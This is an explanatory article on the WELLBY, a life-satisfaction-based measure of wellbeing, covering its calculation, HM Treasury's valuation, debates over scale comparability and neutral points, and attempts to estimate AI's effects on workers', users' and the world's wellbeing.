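# The WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year) as a measure of AI's effects on people

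## What a WELLBY is and how it is calculated

A WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a unit for measuring how much better or worse people's lives go. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person, for one year. Economists at the London School of Economics proposed it so that governments could compare policies with very different aims, such as a bus route and a course of therapy, by their effect on life satisfaction. The Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* compares charities by the WELLBYs they create per thousand dollars donated, and in principle one could also measure the effects of a new technology such as AI in WELLBYs.

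WELLBYs are calculated from answers to a survey question about life satisfaction. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and they answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). About 300,000 people a year take the survey, which has included this question since 2011, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021). In the same survey, the ONS asks how worthwhile people find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, but those answers are not used to calculate WELLBYs. Analysts work out a policy's effect afterwards by comparing scores, rather than by asking respondents what the policy did for them, because naming a thing makes people exaggerate its importance.

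Much of the international data comes from a slightly different question, the Cantril ladder, which the polling company Gallup uses. People place their life on a ladder where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst. *A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) notes that much the same things predict the answers to both questions in most rich countries, though less so in Latin America. A point on the ladder therefore roughly approximates a point of life satisfaction, and a total of ladder scores is not strictly a total of WELLBYs.

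### How it differs from a QALY

The WELLBY extends an older measure from health economics, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is one year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Researchers commonly measure health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The fractions originally came from surveys in which people evaluated hypothetical states of health, whereas a WELLBY starts from people's ratings of their own lives. Loneliness or a bad job lowers life satisfaction to whatever extent it matters to the person, but it lowers QALYs only if it shows up as a health problem.

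A QALY is also worth several WELLBYs, because a healthy person lives one QALY a year but may have a life satisfaction of 8 out of 10. The two units overlap, so an analyst who adds the QALYs from a treatment to the life satisfaction gained from it counts part of the benefit twice. HM Treasury therefore tells analysts to keep using QALYs where they have direct evidence on health.

### Adding up points and years

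Most policies change how well people live and leave the length of their lives alone. The number of WELLBYs such a policy produces is the gap between life satisfaction with the policy and without it, summed over people and years:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\frac{LS^{\text{with}}_{it}-LS^{\text{without}}_{it}}{(1+r)^{t}}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the total change in WELLBYs, $i$ is a person, $N$ is the number of people, $t$ is a year (with the present year as 0), and $T$ is the last year in which the policy makes a difference. $LS^{\text{with}}_{it}$ is person $i$'s life satisfaction in year $t$ if the policy goes ahead, and $LS^{\text{without}}_{it}$ is what it would have been otherwise, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person in the same year, so an appraisal's accuracy depends on how well it estimates the missing one. HM Treasury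 puts most trust in well-designed randomised trials and natural experiments, and almost none in very small trials of trivial interventions.

The discount rate $r$ reduces the weight given to later effects. The 2021 guidance sets it at 1.5% a year for the first thirty years and lower after that. Money is discounted at a higher rate because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will do less for them. That reasoning does not apply to a point of life satisfaction. Frijters and colleagues split the 1.5% into 1% for the risk that a catastrophe disrupts the plan and 0.5% for caring less about future generations. They add that the economist Nicholas Stern thought the total was too high.

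Suppose one programme raises a person's life satisfaction by 0.5 points for two years, and another raises it by 0.3 points for five. Without discounting, the first produces 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 WELLBY and the second produces 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. With a discount rate of 1.5% a year and the present year counted in full, the totals are 0.99 and 1.46. The discount rate would have to reach nearly 40% to reverse the order. A mistake about duration could reverse it much more easily. If the 0.3-point gain fades after three years, the second programme produces only 0.9 WELLBYs before discounting. People adapt to many changes, so how long an effect lasts often matters more than its size at the first follow-up survey.

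Subtracting scores year by year breaks down when a policy changes how long someone lives, because a dead person has no score to subtract. Frijters and Krekel (2025), in *WELLBY*, describe the unit as capturing both the quality and the length of life, and to capture length one has to add up whole levels of life satisfaction:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i}\frac{LS_{it}}{(1+r)^{t}}$$

$W$ is now the total for everyone's remaining life, $LS_{it}$ is person $i$'s life satisfaction in year $t$, and $T_i$ is the last year that person is alive. The other symbols keep their meaning. The analyst calculates $W$ with and without the policy and takes the difference.

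A drug might give someone with ten years left at a score of 7 an eleventh year, but have side effects that lower every year's score to 6.5. Without discounting, the drug raises their total from 70 WELLBYs to 71.5, a gain of 1.5. This treats 0 as the neutral point, the score at which an extra year adds no value. With a neutral point of 2, the gain becomes a loss of 0.5. Both formulas also assume linearity, meaning that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8.

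### The case for making wellbeing the goal

Counting WELLBYs assumes that life satisfaction is worth measuring. Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2020) go further in *A happy choice*, the journal version of the 2019 paper, and argue that wellbeing should be the goal of government. They write that Western thinkers since the Enlightenment have commonly assumed that the state should make its people happier, and have argued mainly about whether to aim at that directly or to rely on proxies such as economic growth and physical health. Economists gave up on measuring happiness for about sixty years from 1930, after Lionel Robbins insisted that economics could not choose between ends, but governments still have to choose. Moving money from policing to hospitals helps some people at the expense of others, and ranking each person's preferences does not show how large the gains and losses are.

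Frijters and colleagues give evidence that the proxies do not move closely with wellbeing. They report that sixty years of economic growth in the United States brought no growth in happiness. In British data they cite, seven factors together explain 19% of the variation in adults' life satisfaction. Diagnosed depression or anxiety accounts for 46% of that explained variation, and income for 10%. They conclude that the cheapest gains probably lie in mental health and social relationships. The 46% should be read with some care, because being depressed and being dissatisfied with one's life are partly the same thing, but income's small share is harder to explain away.

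The four economists want governments to use citizens' own evaluations of their lives rather than an index of things that experts think good for people, such as literacy and life expectancy. Their reason is partly political. Asking people to judge their own lives treats them as political agents and puts their judgement above that of officials. They also think it important that people broadly agree that their government exists to serve their combined wellbeing.

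Their other reasons are empirical. Friends and relatives can predict a person's score fairly well. Low scores predict earlier death and, among married people, divorce. In an experiment by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, people chose between hypothetical options such as more sleep or more income. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of their choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life, including control and social status, raised the share of variation explained only from 38% to 41%.

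This evidence supports using life satisfaction as a measure more than it supports making it the goal. Someone who rates their own life a 6 is not agreeing that the state should maximise the sum of everyone's ratings, and some people in Benjamin's experiment chose the option they expected to make them less happy.

Frijters and colleagues concede that people can lie, that questionnaire design can shift the answers, and that whole-number scores are coarse. They also concede that small children and people with severe dementia cannot answer at all, so a carer would have to answer for them. But they point out that health services adopted the QALY in a rough form too, and then spent decades improving it.

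They propose a simple rule for spending a fixed budget. Rank every policy by wellbeing gained per pound, start at the top, and stop when the money runs out. An invented example from HM Treasury shows the arithmetic for two ways of helping patients in deprived areas:

| | Eight weeks of support | Twelve weeks of group activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | £2,000 | £550 |
| Gain at first | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
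| Gain later in the year | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Average over the year | 0.63 points | 0.55 points |
| Cost per WELLBY | about £3,200 | £1,000 |

The eight-week programme does more for each patient, but the group activity produces more WELLBYs for the same money. £100,000 buys 50 places on the programme, worth about 32 WELLBYs, or about 180 places in the group activity, worth about 100.

### The price of £13,000

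This kind of ranking cannot show whether either programme is better than a new road whose benefits are measured in pounds. British officials normally compare options in money, so HM Treasury valued a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices.

The £10,000 value of a WELLBY comes from the QALY, which the government already valued at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. To convert this to a price per point, officials had to decide how many points of life satisfaction separate good health from a state as bad as death. They set good health at 8, roughly the average score of people with no health problems. A small British study had found that people become indifferent between living and dying at a score of about 2. But more people report a score of 2 or less than take their own lives, which suggests a lower figure, so officials assumed 1. The difference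 is seven points, so one QALY equals seven WELLBYs, and each WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023. If officials had used 2 instead of 1, each WELLBY would have been worth about £11,700.

The £16,000 comes from the link between income and life satisfaction. If life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, an extra pound raises it by β/M, where M is a person's income and β is the strength of the link. One point of life satisfaction is therefore worth M/β. The economist Daniel Fujiwara estimated β at 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, which HM Treasury converted to 1.96 on the 0-to-10 scale. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 gives £15,649, which officials rounded up to £16,000. The £13,000 is the midpoint of the two rounded figures.

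The range reflects the difference between two methods, not a statistical margin of error, and its upper end depends heavily on the choice of β. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), a review of the alternatives, gives 0.35 to 0.50 as the most robust estimate of income's long-run effect. At 0.35, a WELLBY would be worth around £80,000, more than the roughly £70,000 the government puts on a year of healthy life. The officials considered such values implausibly high compared with those already in use. They chose a value that is consistent with the QALY and that analysts can apply by simple multiplication, but acknowledged that it may be too low. The £13,000 is best read as a convention that keeps the value of wellbeing consistent with the values used for health spending, and it should be reviewed if the value of a QALY changes.

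Analysts apply the same price to rich and poor people for reasons of equity. They raise it for later years in line with inflation and with growth in national income per person.

HM Treasury cites an estimate that losing a job lowers life satisfaction in the UK by 0.46 points for as long as the person stays out of work, on top of the effect of lost wages. At £13,000 per WELLBY, that is a loss of £5,980 a year. Suppose that 1,000 unemployed people join a training scheme and 300 of them spend the next year in work, but a comparison group suggests that 200 would have found jobs anyway. The scheme then moved 100 people into work, a gain of 46 WELLBYs, or £598,000, with a range from £460,000 to £736,000. Counting all 300 would overstate the gain as 138 WELLBYs. Analysts count higher wages separately. The Scottish Government has used this approach to value moves from unemployment into work.

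Prices reached this way need not match what people say they would pay. A study for the water company Anglian Water linked survey answers to flood records and found that sewage flooding inside the home lowered life satisfaction by about half a point. After several further steps, HM Treasury put the harm at £145,220 per property, while customers' stated willingness to pay implied £101,500. Part of the gap may arise because customers were valuing a hypothetical risk, whereas the study used floods that had happened. Unmeasured differences between flooded and unflooded households could also contribute.

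### Who has adopted it

The UK brought the WELLBY into official guidance in July 2021. New Zealand is the other government usually credited with adopting it, in 2022. It has made little progress elsewhere. A member of the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of researchers who answer surveys on wellbeing questions, searched the statistics bureaus of Australia, India, China, France, Germany and the United States and found no mention of it.

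Even in the UK, the WELLBY has a modest role. The WELLBY guidance is a supplement to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (updated February 2026), the manual that government departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. *The Green Book* defines social value as all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. Wellbeing here has the broad sense used in welfare economics, and life satisfaction is only one way to measure it.

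On 23 June 2026 the Labour MP Peter Lamb asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing supplement. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) record that she pointed to the 2021 document, said the February update had reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing, and then turned to investment outside London. She offered Lamb a meeting with a minister but gave no date for a revision.

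## Whether life satisfaction scores can be added up

A department that multiplies WELLBYs by £13,000 assumes that all points of life satisfaction are interchangeable. It counts a point gained by a miserable person the same as one gained by a contented person, a point in Uganda the same as one in Britain, and a point reported after therapy the same as one reported before it. Economists and philosophers have challenged all of these assumptions, with uneven success.

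### Linearity

Suppose programme A moves one person's life satisfaction score from 3 to 5 and programme B moves another's from 8 to 9. On the raw scale, A produces the larger gain, 2 points against 1. But suppose a person's wellbeing is the square of their score. A's gain is then 25 − 9 = 16 and B's is 81 − 64 = 17, so B's is larger. Squaring leaves everyone in the same order, so the survey answers fit both scales equally well.

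A more basic doubt is whether happiness comes in amounts at all. If it doesn't, even a national average would be meaningless. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* separates this doubt from the question of whether people's answers track those amounts. Most people in the debate accept that happiness comes in amounts and focus on the second question.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that the answers cannot tell us even which of two groups is happier on average. Many happiness surveys offer only a few answers, such as very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. People who give the same answer may differ in intensity in ways the studies cannot measure, as Bond told Purdue University (2019). An analyst who wants an average has to assume some distribution for the happiness behind the answers, usually the bell-shaped normal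 distribution. But if happiness $h$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, stretching the top of the scale by taking wellbeing to be $e^{h}$ gives an average of

$$E[e^{h}]=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

If normally distributed scores are transformed exponentially, a group's average wellbeing depends on the spread of its scores as well as their mean. Suppose one group has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. After the transformation, the first group has the lower average wellbeing, 4.48 against 4.57, because the second has more people at the very top. Some exponential transformation can reverse the ranking of two such groups unless their variances are exactly equal.

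Bond and Lang reran nine well-known results in the empirical companion to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, including the U-shaped path of happiness over a lifetime and the effects of marriage, children and disability. None of them held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. One of the nine was the Easterlin paradox, the finding about growth and happiness that Frijters and colleagues rely on. Bond and Lang found that it appears or disappears depending on whether happiness is distributed normally or log-normally.

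Fabian (2024) explains why a 2004 finding that happiness researchers thought had settled the matter was weaker evidence than it looked. Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Paul Frijters had found that it made little difference whether they treated the answers as evenly spaced numbers or only as ordered categories. The two methods agreed partly because they shared an assumption. The standard method for ordered answers assumes that underlying satisfaction is normally distributed, and when the reported scores are also normally distributed, this amounts to assuming a linear scale.

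Better replies draw on how people use the scale. Michael Plant, the philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, argues in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (2024) that respondents want to be understood. Because the question doesn't say how far apart the numbers are, they interpret the scale as they expect others to, and the obvious interpretation is that the steps are equal. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald followed people over time and found that the chance of someone leaving a job or home rose almost linearly as their satisfaction with it fell. This is reassuring, but it implies equal steps between scores only if the chance of leaving also changes linearly with wellbeing itself.

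The most direct evidence comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. They asked people in Britain and the United States how satisfied they were with their lives, and then had them place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, at whatever distances matched what they had meant. To score the result, they compared how uneven the gaps were with how uneven they could possibly be:

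$$C=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation of the gaps}}$$

A perfectly linear scale has a $C$ of 0, and a scale on which a single step covers the whole range has a $C$ of 1. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average $C$ was 0.174. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a $C$ above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17. In one of these, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units.

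Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. Around 60% could change sign under some order-preserving transformation, so Bond and Lang were right that such reversals are possible. When they allowed only transformations with a $C$ of 0.15 to 0.20, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the share fell to 25%. With the same restriction, almost none of the papers' main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level could change sign.

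So the scale is good enough to show that unemployment makes people less satisfied. But WELLBYs also require knowing how much less, and the same results are discouraging on that point. In data from 1.2 million Americans, a linear scale implies that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With a $C$ of up to 0.20, the figure could be between $186,000 and $312,000.

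The squaring in the opening example has a $C$ of about 0.19, hardly more than the average respondent's. But it assumes that everyone distorts the scale in the same direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the pattern of gaps varied fairly unsystematically from person to person, so the distortions should partly cancel in a large group. Even so, a two-to-one advantage may not hold when one programme helps people near the bottom of the scale and the other helps people near the top.

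### Comparing one person's points with another's

People can also differ in where they start counting and in how much of the scale they use. A simple model captures both:

$$u_i=a_i+b_i\times LS_i$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s wellbeing on a scale common to everyone, and $LS_i$ is the score they report. The number $a_i$ reflects a habit of answering high or low, and $b_i$ is the amount of wellbeing that one reported point stands for. When someone's score changes, $a_i$ drops out:

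$$\Delta u_i=b_i\times \Delta LS_i$$

If one person would rate every life two points higher than a neighbour would, this therefore doesn't affect the total as long as the analyst counts only changes. Differences in $b$ still do. If $b$ is 0.5 for one person and 1.5 for another, and both report a gain of two points, the first person's wellbeing has risen by 1 and the second's by 3.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, found a way to measure differences in how people use rating scales. They used the same 0-to-100 slider for wellbeing questions and for calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some calibration questions asked how dark a circle was or how curvy a line was. Others described a situation and asked people to rate it as though it were their own. If one person consistently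 rates the same circles darker than everyone else does, or spreads their ratings more widely, the difference must lie mostly in how they use the slider.

Their main sample was 3,358 American online workers. People who gave high ratings to circles and lines tended slightly to give high ratings to their own lives too (a correlation of 0.12), which suggests that part of a wellbeing score reflects a habit of answering. The economists estimated how much each person stretched or compressed the scale compared with the average, and for 95% of people this stretch was between 0.4 and 1.6. In the model above, $b$ is the inverse of the stretch, so one reported point stood for as much as 2.5 points of wellbeing or as little as 0.6. The habit was also stable, with nearly 90% of the variation in stretch persisting when people answered the questions again, typically seven weeks later.

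A fourfold difference matters less for WELLBY totals because they are sums over many people. Age, income, education and the other characteristics Benjamin and colleagues recorded explained only 14% of the variation in stretch, so most of it lies within groups and would largely average out when groups are compared. Correcting for scale use barely changed the links between life satisfaction and those characteristics, although it did change several of the corresponding results for anxiety.

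About two fifths of the differences in how people used the scale were specific to the kind of thing being rated, so questions about circles cannot correct for a habit that appears only when people judge their lives. A sample of Americans also cannot show whether a point on the scale means the same in Kampala as in Manchester, which is what a charity evaluator would most like to know.

### When the programme changes the scale

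Randomised trials work well when people have fixed habits of scoring high or low, because random assignment spreads high and low scorers about evenly across the treatment and control groups. The groups stop being comparable if the treatment changes how people answer, a change called response shift.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Shifts in subjective well being scales* describes someone who rates their life 8 out of 10, then has an experience that convinces them life could be far better than they had imagined. They now rate their life 8 out of 50. Their life is no worse, but their answer on a questionnaire that still stops at 10 would drop to 1.6.

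Suppose therapy raises patients' wellbeing by a full point but also raises their standards, so that they give the same life a score 0.4 lower than before. If the control group's standards don't change, a trial will show a gain of only 0.6, and enrolling more patients won't correct the error. If the therapy had instead led patients to give the same life a score 0.4 higher, the trial would show a gain of 1.4. Benjamin and colleagues therefore conclude that experimenters can ignore how people use the scale only if the treatment doesn't affect how they use it.

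A change in how someone uses the scale can also be mistaken for adaptation. When someone's score falls after a serious injury and later recovers, researchers usually infer that the person has got used to the injury. The person might instead have lowered their standard for what counts as a 7. In that case, an analyst who treats the recovery as real will count too few years of harm.

Asking both groups calibration questions after the treatment would detect a general change in how they use numbers, but it would probably miss the convert in the forum post, whose idea of a good life has changed but who sees circles as before. It also isn't always clear what a correction should remove. A patient who stops measuring their life against an impossible ideal may be using the scale differently, or may be better off.

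### What life satisfaction leaves out

Even a linear scale that everyone used in the same way would be incomplete if people wanted things it didn't measure. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), about 4,600 Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical packages that improved different aspects of their lives. They put a high value on happiness and life satisfaction, but also on family, health, security, values and freedoms. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) covered 126 aspects of life and drew on over half a million choices by 896 people. They valued a one-point improvement most when it was in family wellbeing, financial security or health. The paper suggests that current theories may overemphasise abstract goods such as happiness and life satisfaction.

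People's real choices also differ from the ones they expect would make them most satisfied. In 2014 Benjamin and colleagues published a survey of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. The students also predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives at each one. Their rankings and their predictions implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige and location. Some students were knowingly giving up satisfaction for something else. Poor forecasting can't explain the difference, because the comparison used the students' own forecasts.

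One reply is that much of what people want is somebody else's wellbeing. A parent who accepts a duller life so that a child can have a better one loses WELLBYs, but the child gains them and the total counts both. This reply covers family, but hardly prestige or freedom. Another reply is that predicted life satisfaction matched the students' choices in the hospital study more closely than predicted happiness did, so it is a reasonable choice if a government must use a single question. But people who understood the trade-off might still reject a policy that raised their life satisfaction by restricting their freedom, and the policy's WELLBY total would not show this.

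### The neutral point

The difficulties so far concern people who would be alive with or without the programme. The neutral point does not affect the measured change in their wellbeing, because it is subtracted from both scores and cancels out. But when a programme saves lives, the choice of neutral point can determine the result.

If a child survives malaria and lives 50 more years at a life satisfaction of 5 out of 10, the value of those years depends on the neutral point. With the neutral point at 0, they are worth 50 × 5 = 250 WELLBYs. At 1, which HM Treasury assumes, they are worth 200. At 2, they are worth 50 × (5 − 2) = 150, and at 5 they are worth nothing. The value of any extra years of life that people gain because of AI would depend on the neutral point in the same way.

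Surveys disagree about where the neutral point is, largely because they ask different questions. The Happier Lives Institute's *Comparability linearity and neutrality pilot report* describes a small British survey that tried two wordings. On average, respondents put the point at which life is no longer worth living at about 1.3, and the point at which they are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at about 5.3. If 5.3 were the neutral point, saving the child would count as a loss of 15 WELLBYs. That is better evidence against the second wording than against saving the child, because people who are slightly dissatisfied with their lives rarely think them worthless. The first wording is closer to the right question, but the survey had fewer than a hundred respondents, so its result is weak evidence.

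### Therapy against cash

The charity StrongMinds runs group therapy for women with depression, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, and GiveDirectly gives money to poor households. The Happier Lives Institute estimates that StrongMinds creates about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 donated, roughly five times GiveDirectly's 7.6.

A curved scale is unlikely to overturn that ratio. If wellbeing were the square of the score, the value of a small gain would be proportional to the person's starting score. Cash would then match therapy only if its recipients started about five times as high as the therapy patients, for example at 7.5 against 1.5. Such a difference is unlikely because both charities serve poor people in poor countries. Differences in scale use would close the gap only if a reported point meant five times as much, on average, for people receiving cash. That is more than the difference between the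 two ends of the range that covered 95% of Benjamin's respondents, and group averages should differ far less than individuals do. The neutral point matters little here, but it would matter a great deal in a comparison with the Against Malaria Foundation, whose bednets mainly save the lives of young children.

Much of the therapy's advantage comes from its lower cost anyway. In 2023 the institute estimated that a $1,000 cash transfer and a course of group therapy had about the same total effect per person. The therapy had a larger effect at first, while the effect of the cash lasted longer. But the therapy cost only $100 to $150 a person, so the institute concluded at the time that it was about eight times as cost-effective.

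GiveWell, a charity evaluator that usually recommends programmes against malaria and other causes of child death, reviewed that analysis in 2023 and put the figure at about two. It doubted that the effects would last as long as the institute assumed. The trials mostly measured symptoms of depression, so the institute had to convert the results into life satisfaction scores, and a treatment for depression could easily change scores on a depression questionnaire more than it changes life satisfaction. Patients might also have told interviewers what they thought the charity wanted to hear, and trials with disappointing results might have gone unpublished.

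The institute replied that GiveWell's reductions were based more on its researchers' doubts than on strong evidence, and that therapy still did better than cash on the sceptical estimate. The institute has since lowered its own multiple from eight to five.

StrongMinds' estimated effect would have to be about 80% smaller for it to do no better than cash. GiveWell's concern about what patients told interviewers is its objection closest to response shift, because therapy changes how people talk about their lives in a way that cash probably doesn't. Randomisation cannot remove either problem. GiveWell's doubts about duration and unpublished trials would apply whatever unit was used. A trial that used the life satisfaction question itself, repeatedly over several years, would settle more of this dispute than further work on the shape of the scale.

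## What AI's effects look like in WELLBYs

To put AI's effects into WELLBYs, an analyst needs to know how many people AI affects, how far it moves their life satisfaction from what it would otherwise have been, and how long the change lasts. Nobody appears to have published a complete estimate. The hardest part is working out what people's life satisfaction would have been without AI. AI may change the lives of people who never use it, through their wages, the news they read or the drugs their doctors prescribe, and there is no world without AI to compare them with. Researchers have instead compared some groups of workers and users with others, or asked experts for forecasts.

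### Workers and users

Some of the most careful evidence on workers comes from Germany and ends in 2020, before ChatGPT. Giuntella, König and Stella (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*, followed about 16,000 people in a long-running survey that asks about life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale. They ranked occupations by the share of workers who used digital systems such as text or image processing at least once a week, then compared the more exposed half with the rest before and after German firms began adopting AI faster in 2015. Life satisfaction had moved in parallel in the two groups until then. Afterwards, it fell among the exposed workers relative to the others by about 0.04 standard deviations, or 13% of the effect of being unemployed.

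Assuming a standard deviation of 1.75 points, the gap is 0.07 points, or 70,000 WELLBYs a year for every million exposed workers. But in the journal version, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), Giuntella, König and Stella found no evidence of a sizeable negative effect on wellbeing or mental health over the same years. If anything, exposed workers' health improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physical. Only about 10% of German firms used AI even in 2021, so this is evidence about an early stage of adoption. The design also cancels out any effect AI has on both groups equally, such as making everyone worry about their job, so even perfect data would not give a national total.

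More recent surveys have found links in opposite directions. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* draws on 2026 data and finds that American workers who use AI for more tasks are slightly more satisfied with their lives, by about 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the number of tasks. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, finds a weak negative link. Different definitions of AI may explain some of the disagreement. The American survey counted tasks that people did with AI, while the European measure included software that allocates work and tracks staff. Both results are correlations, and more satisfied workers may be more willing to try new tools.

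Studies of chatbot users have a similar difficulty. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 users of the company's own model, Claude, in March and 624 of them again six months later, according to Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), life satisfaction stayed about the same over that time, while people's confidence in their own abilities slipped from 4.21 to 4.12. But the fall was unrelated to how much they used Claude, and those who used it more over the six months became slightly more confident.

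The unchanged life satisfaction does not mean that Claude had an effect of zero WELLBYs. The participants were already using Claude in March, so their first score included any lasting gain or loss from taking it up. Estimating the effect would require a comparison with the same people's lives without Claude, which an observational study does not provide. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both.

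Randomly assigning people to stop using AI comes closer to the right comparison. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Their emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly. A loneliness score cannot be converted into WELLBYs without further assumptions, and the total would be tiny anyway because the trial was so short. A gain of 0.1 points in life satisfaction lasting two weeks would be worth 0.1 × 2/52, or about 0.004 WELLBYs per person. The trial also measured the effect of a few people giving up AI while their friends and employers kept using it, which may differ from the effect of a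 world without AI.

In February 2025, Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues asked members of the World Wellbeing Panel whether advances in AI since 2000 had improved human wellbeing (*Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*, 2025). Of 26 experts, 17 neither agreed nor disagreed, 5 disagreed and 4 agreed. David Blanchflower, an economist at Dartmouth, wrote that there was little evidence either way. Daniel Benjamin, who led the work on scale use, agreed completely because AI had raised productivity. Paul Frijters disagreed, pointing out that wellbeing had declined since 2010, just as AI was coming into use. Both inferred AI's effect rather than measuring it, Benjamin from productivity and Frijters from a trend with many other possible causes.

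### A nearly flat forecast

Forecasters expect the world's average score on the Cantril ladder to change little even if AI improves quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a June and July 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). That average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040, across different speeds of AI progress, are about 5.5 to 5.6, and none is above 6.1. Respondents often pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic had hardly changed the global average. Some also doubted that the wealth from AI would be widely shared.

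A small change in a global average amounts to a large number of WELLBYs. The world will have about 9 billion people in 2040, so the difference between 5.5 and 5.6 is 0.1 × 9 billion = 900 million ladder points a year, or very roughly 900 million WELLBYs. At the UK Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY, that would be worth nearly £12 trillion. The forecasts are too coarse to show whether AI would cause a difference of that size.

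### Ten more years of life

The same experts expect AI to make a large difference to how long people live. Their median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 in 2023. The institute gives no WELLBY figure for this, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose that Americans rate their lives at 7 out of 10 in both cases, and ignore discounting:

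| Neutral point | WELLBYs in 85 years | WELLBYs in 95 years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 595 | 665 | 70 |
| 1 | 510 | 570 | 60 |
| 2 | 425 | 475 | 50 |
| 5 | 170 | 190 | 20 |

Average life satisfaction stays at 7, so a survey of living people would show no change. With the neutral point at 1, the ten extra years are worth 60 WELLBYs. To gain as much from improving an 85-year life, life satisfaction would have to be 0.7 points higher in every year, which is more than the rise in any of the institute's median ladder forecasts.

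Average satisfaction could fall while the total rises. If people spent the ten extra years in poor health and rated them at 4, each person would still gain 30 WELLBYs, but their lifetime average would drop from 7 to 6.7. Discounting also reduces the gain, because the extra years come at the end of life. At a constant 1.5% a year, counted from birth, the 60 WELLBYs shrink to about 16.

Lives saved in poorer countries would be just as hard to see in the ladder scores. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, a difference of about 1.1 million. If each survivor lived another 30 years at a score of 5, and the neutral point were 1, the gain would be 120 WELLBYs per survivor, or 132 million for one year's survivors. Spread across nearly 10 billion people, that is about 0.01 points each.

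### What users would want for giving up chatbots

The institute also asked about willingness to accept, the payment a person would require to give something up for a set time. The median expert thought American adults who use chatbots would want an average of $450 a month to go without them in 2026, or $5,400 a year.

The institute leaves this figure in dollars. Converting it into life satisfaction takes an exchange rate and an adjustment for inflation, because the Treasury's £13,000 is in 2019 prices. With assumed values of $1.35 to the pound and a 30% rise in British prices since 2019, and no adjustment for growth in real incomes, the result is:

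$$\frac{450\times 12\div 1.35}{13{,}000\times 1.30}=\frac{4{,}000}{16{,}900}\approx 0.24$$

Each user would therefore gain 0.24 points of life satisfaction from a year of access, about half of what a person loses by being unemployed. The experts forecast $1,500 a month for 2030 under rapid progress, which, converted the same way, would be 0.79 points, well above the effect of unemployment. These estimates are hard to reconcile with ladder scores that hardly change.

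Part of the answer is that the two forecasts cover different people. The $450 forecast is for chatbot users in the United States, while the ladder forecast is for the whole world. Even if all of the roughly 340 million Americans gained 0.24 points, the global average would rise by only 0.01.

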